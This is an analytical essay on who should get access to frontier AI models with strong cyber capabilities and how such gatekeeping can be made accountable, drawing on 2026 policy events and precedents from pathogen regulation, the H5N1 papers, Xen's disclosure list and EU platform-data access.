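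Several plausible cases support the fourth step. Two rival governments may each claim to be defending the same country's tax records. An elected government may apply for access while it is dismantling the courts. Political scientists have long disagreed about how to measure democracy. A security certificate cannot show whether a particular ministry defends its citizens or spies on them.

The appeal to the UN principles is weaker. They are not binding law, and the duty to avoid contributing to abuses applies more to admitting a dangerous recipient than to refusing a safe one. Following them would also require a company to check its applicants' human rights records itself, so they are an odd basis for concluding that companies should not make such judgements.

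The difficulty of a question does not by itself show that a company has no right to decide it. Judges and surgeons have the right to make hard decisions, and the fact that they will often get them wrong is a reason for second opinions and appeals. The problem with a company deciding in these cases is that it settles questions of value for people who cannot replace it. People can doubt their right to make a decision even when they find it easy. The Seattle minister told Alexander that he felt forced to make decisions he "had no right to make", although the correct choice had seemed clear to him every time.

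The argument against a company making these judgments is much better if it rests on the company's lack of a public mandate, but it then needs a public body with a better claim to decide. The US government has a better claim where Americans are concerned, but it is hardly neutral about which foreign ministries deserve protection, and no international body makes these decisions. Until one does, a company cannot stay out of politics by refusing to judge, because admitting nobody from a contested country helps whichever side already has the better hackers.

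The argument also applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Whether a water utility is a credible defender of its own pumps is not much of a political question. A company can decide cases like this on published grounds and seek outside judgement on contested ones. It can also avoid some contested cases by using the model to repair shared software, since a patch for Linux protects both a government and its opponents.

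### Access across borders

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, it added organisations from more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. According to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU agency ENISA had also received access. Access was still uneven. JPMorganChase had been one of the first partners in April, but no European bank had the model by mid-June (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

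Three days after the US directive of 12 June cut off foreign nationals, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France. Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that delegates had discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One source said that the partners could be countries or companies. If a country qualifies, its government can choose which of its hospitals and banks get access, and its voters can complain to that government, whereas if only companies qualify, American officials and developers make that choice.

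The summit did not settle the matter. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, at a lunch with President Trump and other leaders, the heads of the two companies proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but nothing binding came of it. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers to discuss the risks of advanced AI and asked cyber experts to share more information, but did not mention access to models. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron said that the leaders had agreed to build a platform for cooperation among democracies, which ministers would meet to finalise in September.

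The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, which removed the immediate need for an exemption. Talks continued but produced little visible result. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their chair issued a statement on AI security that mentioned a high-level expert group as an option. Four months after the summit, foreign hospitals and banks still had no public scheme to apply to.

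Security is a serious reason to prefer domestic recipients. American authorities can search, fine or prosecute a company in Ohio, but they need another government's help to do the same abroad. A foreign government might also force a recipient to hand over its login. Leicht adds that many countries have not begun to secure their data centres, so running a model there could expose its weights to theft. Leicht also says that wider access makes it easier for rivals to distil the model.

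These reasons justify caution about particular places and recipients, but nationality is a crude way to identify them. The June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, whom American police could arrest as easily as anyone else. Anthropic also cannot use the Seattle committee's argument about taxes, because its foreign customers help pay for its models too.

Most countries depend on software that companies elsewhere write and repair. When Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, these countries benefit without having access to the AI capability themselves. But no foreign partner has much reason to examine the software that runs a small country's tax office or health service. Patches can also make things worse for a while, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. A country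 with few security staff therefore bears some of the risk of an access programme it is not part of.

Excluding such countries may not keep them away from capable models for long. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that, on the day the G7 leaders discussed access, China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that restrictions encourage other countries to rely on open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. American officials who worry about Chinese influence therefore have their own reason to treat foreign applicants well.

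Leicht suggests that allies bargain for access by offering cheap energy to American data centres in return for contractual guarantees. If a company broke its contract, its data centre would lose power. This could make access more dependable than a diplomatic promise would, but access would still depend on a country's resources. A poorer country with an unreliable grid would have much less to bargain with than one with hydroelectric dams.

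A foreign applicant can accept being refused if the reason is that nobody could investigate or punish misuse in its country. That reason applies equally to every applicant there, and the country can address it, for example by signing an inspection agreement. If the reason is only that the applicant is foreign, the applicant cannot answer it or change it.

### Maintainers and independent researchers

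Open-source maintainers score very well on some of the seven grounds and badly on others. A single volunteer may look after code that runs on millions of devices, with no security department and no income from the work. The same volunteer cannot pay, has no contract with an AI company and may use a personal laptop. The Linux Foundation was among the first partners, and the June group included nonprofits that produce key code, according to Bloomberg. This helps large projects backed by an organisation, but a small library used by thousands of other programs is easier to overlook if no foundation supports it.

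It is also hard to know whom to trust. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A contributor using what seems to have been a false name had spent more than two years earning the right to help run the project, then planted it. Maintaining important code is therefore good evidence that someone needs access, but it isn't enough to show that they mean well.

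Many maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, so a tested patch or a paid assistant may help them more than direct access to a model that finds more flaws. Offering this help instead of access also avoids having to secure a volunteer's laptop. But some maintainers can use the model well, and a gatekeeper should not refuse them access because it has offered other help.

Independent researchers are harder to assess because they usually look for flaws in other people's products and are not responsible for protecting any particular group of users. They would get almost no credit if access depended on how many people each recipient protects. Yet they can find flaws that a vendor has missed or would rather not publicise, so the vendor's access is not a substitute for theirs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for the tier that covers writing exploits. It would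 be fairer to consider what researchers have done, such as whether they have reported flaws privately and waited for the repair, and to let those without an employer work in an environment that the gatekeeper monitors closely.

Some outside researchers test the AI models themselves. RUSI argues that they will need deeper access as models become more capable, but that there is no agreement on how much is enough. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. A tester's existing business relationship with a company should either be ignored or count against them, because someone who depends on the company's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

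## What accountability requires

A gatekeeper can publish fair grounds for choosing recipients and then ignore them. The grounds constrain it only if someone can find this out and act on it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

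Bovens defined accountability narrowly because the word had become a general term of praise, which made it hard to establish whether an institution was accountable. His definition excludes press releases, because they are addressed to nobody in particular and nobody can question them. It also excludes accounts that the actor is free to withhold.

Bovens counts bad publicity, a call for a minister's resignation and a veto over the actor's decision as consequences, not only fines or dismissal. Consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. An audit office usually can't punish an agency for wasting money, but parliament can read its report and put pressure on the minister. So a reviewer with no power to admit a refused applicant could still hold a gatekeeper to account, as long as someone else would act on the reviewer's findings.

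### Transparency, responsibility and consultation

Anthropic's public dashboard of software flaws provides transparency without accountability. Anyone can see how many flaws its models have reported and how many of those flaws maintainers have fixed. But Anthropic publishes the figures voluntarily, no particular body has to examine them, and the company faces no consequences if the number of fixes stays low.

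A person can act responsibly without anyone else knowing. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company spends a weekend rereading refused applications, worried about having misjudged a small hospital. The reviewer is acting responsibly, but nobody could have demanded the rereading, and nobody will ask about the result.

Consultation comes before a decision, and accountability comes after it. US officials let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google comment on a draft framework for covered models. This gave the companies a chance to suggest changes but no power to make officials justify the final text.

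Accountability can also exist without the other three. An access manager might have to defend every refusal at a closed meeting with auditors who can reverse it and cut the manager's pay. The public would learn nothing, applicants would have no say, and the manager might not care about them. The manager would still be accountable, which matters when a gatekeeper has good reason to keep something secret.

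### To whom a gatekeeper should answer

The auditors in that example might care only about lost sales, so a gatekeeper can meet Bovens's definition and still answer to the wrong people. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two views of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account: those who entrusted them with power (the delegation model) or those affected by their actions (the participation model). World Bank officials say the Bank answers to the states that gave it its powers, while its critics complain that it does not answer to the people who live with its policies. They can both be right, because the officials are applying the delegation model and the critics the participation model.

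Anthropic's managers hold their power on behalf of the company's owners. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models are safe. Investors can punish a company that loses money, but they never had the authority to decide which hospitals go without a defence, so they could not have delegated it to anyone. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes Anthropic as behaving like a regulator because it set the terms on which others could learn of flaws and use the model, but a regulator normally answers to a legislature.

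The delegation model fits the US government better. Officials who approve trusted partners answer to a president, and Congress can question them, at least in principle. But the decisions also affect people in other countries, who have delegated no authority to the president or Congress.

Taken literally, the participation model would give everyone affected by an access decision an equal say in it. For a decision about a large software supplier, that would include hundreds of millions of people, among them the attackers the restriction is meant to stop. A more modest version would let affected people, such as refused applicants and hospital patients, file complaints that the gatekeeper must answer.

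Grant and Keohane also ask how much freedom the power-holder should have. An agent in the strict sense fails if it departs from its instructions. A trustee has discretion, and can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the trustee's powers and served the purpose they were given for. A gatekeeper is closer to a trustee, because nobody can tell it in advance who should get access to the next model.

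Project Glasswing's stated purpose is to secure critical software, so a forum could ask whether each of the 150 organisations admitted in June served that purpose. It would need to know who they were, and Anthropic has not publicly named them.

Two bodies that must agree on a decision still need to answer to a forum. Grant and Keohane treat checks and balances as a separate safeguard from accountability because they work before a decision, while accountability works after it. When Anthropic and the US government review an application together, each can stop the other from admitting a bad recipient, but no third party examines their decision if they wrongly refuse a good one.

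### Four conditions for refusing people fairly

American health insurers are also private companies that refuse people things they need. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what would give patients reason to accept such refusals. People disagree about which treatments deserve limited money, and no agreed principle settles every case, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a fair procedure. They proposed four conditions:

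- Publicity: The decisions and the reasons for them are open to the people they affect.
- Relevant reasons: The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs fairly with limited resources.
- Revision and appeal: People can challenge a decision, and the decider can change it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the decider meets the other three conditions.

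A scheme can meet all four conditions and still wrongly refuse someone access, though the mistake will be easier to find and correct. The condition about reasons is the most open to abuse, because somebody must decide who counts as fair-minded. If the gatekeeper made that decision itself, it could dismiss its critics as unreasonable.

The table applies the conditions to the three schemes as they stood in early December 2026.

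| Condition | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Partly met: public admission rules, but no promise to explain refusals | Partly met: public factors, but unexplained internal checks | Not met: the government withholds the text |
| Relevant reasons | Partly met on paper; unknown in practice | Partly met on paper; unknown in practice | Unknown |
| Revision and appeal | Partly met: applicants can reapply, but no published appeal | Barely met: some applicants can try again, but no published appeal | Unknown: no public procedure |
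| Enforcement | No known outside enforcer | No known outside enforcer | Partly met: courts and Congress, with little information |

Anthropic does best on publicity because its published rules are the most detailed. Under the US framework, even the extent of the government's reviews is unclear. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

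Most of the grounds that the two companies publish, such as identity, account security and permission to test a system, are relevant. Neither company fully meets the standard, because Anthropic can still refuse a fully qualified firm and OpenAI's criteria could favour well-known companies. No outsider has examined a sample of refusals to see which grounds the companies actually use. The purpose stated in the executive order is also relevant, but the grounds on which officials apply it are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are good.

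Anthropic scores slightly higher than OpenAI on revision because it lets any refused applicant reapply, while OpenAI's Daybreak offers only some individuals another attempt. Either company may have an internal complaints process that it does not advertise, and the government's unpublished framework may describe an appeal.

The last row shows that, oddly, the most secretive scheme is the only one whose documents outsiders can demand in court, as Protect Democracy has done. A right to request records is a weak form of enforcement, but applicants refused by Anthropic or OpenAI lack even that. The government's role in Anthropic's highest tier does not fill the gap, because the government helps make decisions about access and does not review them.

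Adding up the entries in each column would be a mistake, because a good result on publicity may not last without enforcement. A company could withdraw its published rules or stop following them.

### When the reasons are dangerous

A gatekeeper that publishes its reason for a restriction may show attackers where to look, whereas an insurer can publish its reason for refusing a drug without making the disease worse. The hardest case so far involves discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and lets a computer check whom it is communicating with. AI companies reported these discoveries to the US government in 2026.

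Anthropic could speak freely about two attacks that its researchers had developed using Mythos Preview, and it published them in July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

Three US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography currently in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. A day later NIST (2026), which sets civilian standards, gave similar advice in a short statement that did not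 name the affected algorithms.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and the companies had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

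The statement did not mention a pause in research, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was also considering rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

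A cryptographer in Brazil who tests encryption for a bank might find that a model now refuses to help. A full explanation of the refusal might name the algorithm with the weakness, and even a hint can be informative. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the software maintainer Filippo Valsorda looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The inference may be wrong, but an attacker could make it too.

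Saying so little also did harm. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. But the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had already fallen sharply. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and take down important systems in the process. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have agreed to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they speak out, which would make it hard for them to act as a public check on anyone.

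*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for caution in disclosing discoveries but against slowing the research that produces them. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article acknowledges. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it. She also argues that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, because these will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Defenders may still need time to prepare before the details of a discovery are published.

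This is a good argument for letting the research continue, but it does not fully address one of the officials' fears. According to VandeHei, they worried that China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would keep the companies from producing new results that could be stolen. The value of a pause therefore depends on how soon others would reach the same results on their own. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, a long pause could let adversaries learn of the next weakness before American defenders do.

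OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". But someone needs to check how it makes those decisions. The NSA protects American secrets but also breaks other people's codes, so it may gain from keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions. He thinks the government's existing process for disclosing flaws favours secrecy, and doubts that it covers attacks on the underlying mathematics.

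The government could publish much of the explanation for a restriction without naming an algorithm: who asked for it, under what legal power, when it ends and where the Brazilian cryptographer can complain. The technical reason is harder to share, but there are three partial solutions.

### Review by cleared outsiders

A gatekeeper can show the full evidence to a few independent experts with security clearances. The experts could ask whether the weakness is real, whether the restriction blocks more work than it needs to, and when it should end. If someone must act on their findings, this arrangement meets Bovens's definition even though the public sees none of the evidence.

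The technical part is harder for some discoveries than for others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check an attack like the one on a weaker version of HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but human experts often have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

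Cleared reviewers cannot show the public that they received the whole file or that their judgement was sound. The government that grants the clearances may also be a party to the decision, and could exclude its critics. These problems would be worse for foreign experts. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The cryptographer in Brazil would have to trust a panel that she could probably never join and that could not tell her why it agreed with the restriction.

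### Delayed publication

The gatekeeper can also record its reasons when it makes a decision and publish them later. The usual 90-day wait before disclosing software flaws would be too short here, because one maintainer cannot fix a weakness in mathematics that millions of systems use. Each system has to switch to a different algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, finishing critical ones earlier, and many organisations will be slower.

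Waiting until everyone has switched to new algorithms could postpone publication indefinitely, since some old devices will never switch. A fixed publication date is better, with extensions that someone other than the gatekeeper must approve. But no date is completely safe, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the method for breaking them is public, even if the sender has since changed algorithms.

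Publishing the reasons years later does not help an applicant who needs an answer now. By then, the bank may have hired someone else to test its encryption, and the officials who made the decision may have left. The gatekeeper also has years to improve its justification for the decision.

### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash can be used to detect changes to the story. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash or recover an unknown file from its hash.

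In April Anthropic published hashes of the details of many flaws that maintainers had not yet repaired, and promised to reveal the specifics after a fix was in place. A gatekeeper can treat its reasons for a decision in the same way:

1. It writes a memo, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*.
2. It joins them together and publishes the hash, *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), on the day of the decision.
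3. Later it publishes *m* and *r*. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it equals *c*.

The random number *r* prevents an attacker from guessing the memo. Suppose the memo were a standard sentence that named one of 20 algorithms. Without *r*, an attacker could hash all 20 sentences and see which result matched. If *r* is 256 random bits, the attacker would have 2^256 possible values of *r* to try for each sentence, which is far too many.

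The hash would let the Brazilian cryptographer check in, say, 2028 that the company had not rewritten its memo since 2026. It would also stop the company from showing one memo to cleared reviewers and publishing another, as long as the reviewers checked their copy against the hash.

A matching hash shows only that the memo has not changed since the hash was published. The memo could have been false from the start or left out the real reason, such as a wish to keep out a competitor. A dishonest gatekeeper could also write several memos with different reasons, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the most convenient one. Allowing only one numbered hash per decision would prevent that. Publishing a hash also does not guarantee that the memo will be released, so somebody still needs the power to demand it when the date arrives.

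## How other fields review access

Some fields already have outside bodies that decide who gets access to dangerous or sensitive things. Since 2003 two American agencies have decided which laboratories may work with anthrax, and since October 2025 European regulators have decided which researchers may see the private data of social media platforms. A plan to share bird flu research with selected scientists failed before anyone received any of it. A software project had to rewrite its rules after a recipient pressed it to change a decision. Safeguards from an American court case about film censorship could also apply to AI.

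### Dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or the toxin ricin has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress required such a programme, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run it with the Department of Agriculture. The regulations name every agent and toxin they cover, so a laboratory can look up whether it needs permission.

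The Federal Select Agent Program approves laboratories and people separately. A laboratory describes its rooms, its staff, the agents it wants and the work it plans, and inspectors visit to check. A laboratory that meets every requirement gets a certificate, which it usually has to renew at least every three years. Each person who will have access also needs approval, which depends on an FBI search of electronic records. According to the programme's *Security Risk Assessments* (2013), the FBI runs the same check on the officials responsible for a laboratory and on private organisations that register.

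The FBI looks for anything that makes someone a "restricted person" under a federal statute, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use or being in the country illegally. Officials therefore have very little discretion over individuals, and an old conviction rules out even a highly regarded virologist. A records search also can't show what someone with a clean record intends to do.

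At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval and 230 laboratories and other organisations were registered. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally and six had convictions. The programme had barred between 10 and 30 people in each of the previous nine years.

The FBI set up a process through which a barred person can appeal, according to an early review of the programme by the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded, but this does not show that the appeals were a formality. When the grounds for barring someone are a short list in a statute, an appeal can show that the FBI confused two people or misread a record, but it can't do much for someone who thinks the statute is unfair.

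Laboratories face a different problem, which is delay. The programme had 15 applications for new registrations before it in 2024, of which only three had arrived that year and two dated from 2019. By December it had approved seven, one of them about five years after the application. Applicants had withdrawn two, and six were still under review. The programme did not report refusing any, but waiting for years is not much better for a laboratory than being refused. Applicants may cause some of the delay themselves, since a laboratory cannot pass an inspection until its rooms are ready.

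The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003, work with these agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among workers and no illness among the general public. In 2024 it received nine reports of losses and none of thefts. This is a good record, but it may be due mostly to the inspections, equipment and training. Nobody knows whether any of the 18 people the program barred would have done harm.

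### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers, and the board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others recreate the viruses.

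Scientists who track flu outbreaks had good reason to want those details, which could help them recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. The government therefore said it was working on a mechanism to give the information to "those with a legitimate need", according to a timeline published by the National Academies. The mechanism would have given selective access to knowledge rather than to a model.

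The board's recommendations were not binding, so the decision was the editors'. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that they agreed in principle to cut the papers, but only if the government built the mechanism. Nobody had built one, although John Steinbruner, a security scholar, and his colleagues had concluded about five years earlier, after studying a similar scenario, that the government would need a system for sharing such information. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* describes their study and Steinbruner's frustration.

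A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 ended the plan. The participants decided that redacting the papers would not work, and that a system for giving the full text to selected people would be "impossible to set up on any relevant timescale", in the words of a *Nature* editorial summarised by KFF, a health policy organisation. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories and health ministries around the world needed the details, check who they were and trust them all to keep those details secret, with no criteria, staff or legal power for the task.

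The plan to restrict the details was dropped partly for practical reasons and partly because the participants learned that viruses already circulating in birds had some of the mutations in the new work. People watching for outbreaks therefore needed the details more urgently, and restricting them would have done more harm. A plan that was ready on the first day might still have been dropped, but it would at least have let those people see the papers while the argument continued.

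The NSABB (2012) met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts and data that the public had not seen, then reversed its position and accepted publication. *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, in Scientific American, reported an accusation that the process was biased. Outsiders could hardly assess this accusation because the meeting was closed. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

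The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* later set out what Congress could do about the next such case. One option was to allow only licensed researchers to perform such experiments and see their results. The report warned that this and the other options might reduce the number and quality of studies.

### The Xen Project's early warnings

Xen is free software that lets one computer run many separate virtual machines, and cloud companies have used it to rent those machines to customers. A serious flaw in Xen can let one customer break into another's machine. The project's security team therefore tells a list of organisations about a flaw before it tells the public, usually two working weeks ahead, so they can prepare. Unlike Anthropic's partners, these organisations learn about one flaw at a time, and everyone else learns about it on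 a date set in advance.

*Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Jackson, 2012) gives a security team's account of a dispute over when to publish a flaw. It appeared a week after the flaw became public. The team had warned the organisations on its list on 17 April and planned to publish on 1 May. Three days before publication, one organisation asked for more time. The team refused because its rules did not provide for an extension. The organisation then asked to be put in touch with everyone else on the list, exaggerated how many of them supported it, and pressed the employers of some team members to intervene. The chief executives of several companies became involved.

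None of this worked, but thirteen hours before the deadline the organisation contacted the employer of the person who had discovered the flaw, and the discoverer then asked for a delay. The rules gave the discoverer control over the date, so the team felt bound to agree. The public learned of the flaw on 12 June, six weeks late.

The delay caused problems. By 3 May, people outside the list had begun asking about the flaw, which suggests that somebody had talked, and organisations that were ready on time had to hold back their repairs. But during the extra weeks the team found that its first patch was incomplete, and it sent out a better one on 24 May. The organisation that wanted the delay may have been right about the time needed, even though it got the delay by pressuring people.

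The dispute led the project to reconsider who belonged on the list. The team had received a request from a cloud company that seemed too small to qualify. Jan Beulich, a Xen developer, objected that letting listed companies install fixes early gave them an unfair advantage. After a poll and a public discussion, Xen Project's *Security disclosure process discussion update* proposed admitting public hosting companies and software vendors of any size. The project's senior developers approved the proposal unanimously, according to Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*.

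Xen Project's *Security policy* (2011), which the project has revised many times, sets unusually concrete criteria. A company that only uses Xen internally needs about 300,000 virtual machines to qualify. Volunteer projects qualify based on how much work people put in. Two or three developers who each spend three or four hours a week will very probably qualify, while one developer who spends a few hours a month probably won't. AI companies also have to decide which volunteers maintain something important, but they have published nothing as specific.

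The rules faced another hard test in autumn 2014, when a flaw was widely reported in the press and many organisations wanted to join at once. The policy's change history shows that the project added 27 organisations in the six days from 26 September. According to Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014), the team had to search applicants' websites for evidence that they used Xen at all. It mostly waived the requirement for a "security policy statement" because nobody could say exactly what the phrase meant. But it rejected applicants who only experimented with Xen, sold add-on software or worked as consultants.

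The project responded by reducing the team's discretion. Since February 2015, organisations have had to apply on a public mailing list, where anyone can add information about them (Xen Project, 2015). Applicants must link to public web pages that prove each point. The team cannot accept an incomplete application, and it posts its decision on the list. Once the flaw is public, the team must also disclose any controversial decisions it made in secret. A refused applicant can appeal through the project's governance process.

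In July 2021 the team applied these rules in refusing a request from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, which wanted early warnings so that it could alert the organisations it protects. In a public reply, *Follow-up on ANSSI request to join Xen predisclosure list*, Jackson (2021) wrote that the request did not fit any published category and that "We do not have discretion to waive the requirements." Jackson added that some of the organisations ANSSI protects might qualify in their own right, and explained how the agency could propose a change to the rules. The rule may not have been wise, since a national agency could probably have used the warnings well.

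Leaks have still happened. In late 2012 an organisation on the list published details of seven flaws because it did not cancel its planned announcement after the team extended the secrecy period. The Xen.org security team ended the secrecy at once and told everyone to install the repairs (*Uncontrolled disclosure of advisories XSA-26 to XSA-32*, 2012). The weakness that decided the first dispute was not addressed until December 2025, when *embargo control and crediting of discoverer* (2025) proposed moving control over late changes from the discoverer to the security team, so that organisations on the list could no longer put pressure on one person.

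### Platform data in the European Union

Researchers who study how social media affects elections need data that only the platforms have. Until recently they depended on the platforms' voluntary schemes, which produced limited research, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act took the decision about access away from the companies. An independent regulator in each member state vets researchers, and the regulator in the country where a platform has its European base makes the final decision. For most of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

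The law covers research on "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. Platforms should publish catalogues of the data they hold, but under the European Union's detailed rules researchers may also request data that isn't listed, so a platform can't put embarrassing data off limits by leaving it out of the catalogue.

On 28 October 2025, the day applications opened, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that it failed on five of seven criteria, including data security, independence from commercial interests and the reasons for wanting each kind of data.

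The application also failed to prove that the applicants were qualified researchers. They worked full time at universities, but their documents were in the wrong language. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose view was only advisory, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the Irish regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish. This understandable mistake should be easy to correct.

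This team knew the subject well, as two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how to put Article 40 into practice. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that they treated a legal procedure like a grant application, and that applicants need help from their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They also accept some of the blame for applying before the regulators had issued much guidance, and say that strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. But requiring so much expert help favours large universities, much as requiring certificates favours large security companies.

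The refusal was still more useful than one from Anthropic or OpenAI would have to be, because the researchers learned which criteria they had failed and could have challenged the decision in court. The regulator can also end access later if researchers no longer meet the conditions, according to a legal overview on Mondaq.

The system has been slow to produce results. On 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests for data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). There seem to be no published totals of applications and refusals, so it is unclear whether the Dutch team's experience was typical. Part of the delay probably comes from starting a new system, but one regulator will continue to have most of the work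 because so many of the platforms are based in Ireland.

### Film licences and model weights

In 1962 a Baltimore cinema owner, Ronald Freedman, refused to submit a harmless film about the Irish uprising of 1916 to Maryland's censors before showing it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, his lawyers argued among other things that the state's procedure allowed the censors to delay a film indefinitely. Such a delay could hurt even a cinema owner who eventually won, because few people want to see a film that is several years old.

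The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Freedman in 1965, allowing film licensing only with three safeguards. The censor, not the applicant, must prove that the law does not protect the film. Any restraint before a court rules must only preserve the existing situation and be as brief as sound procedure allows. The applicant must also be able to get a prompt final decision from a court. Maryland revised its law and continued to license films until 1981.

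The safeguards have attracted new interest because governments may start to license the publication of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any such licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. A practical reason is that if a court later decided that weights are speech, it could strike down a law without these protections, and the government would have to start again while the danger remained.

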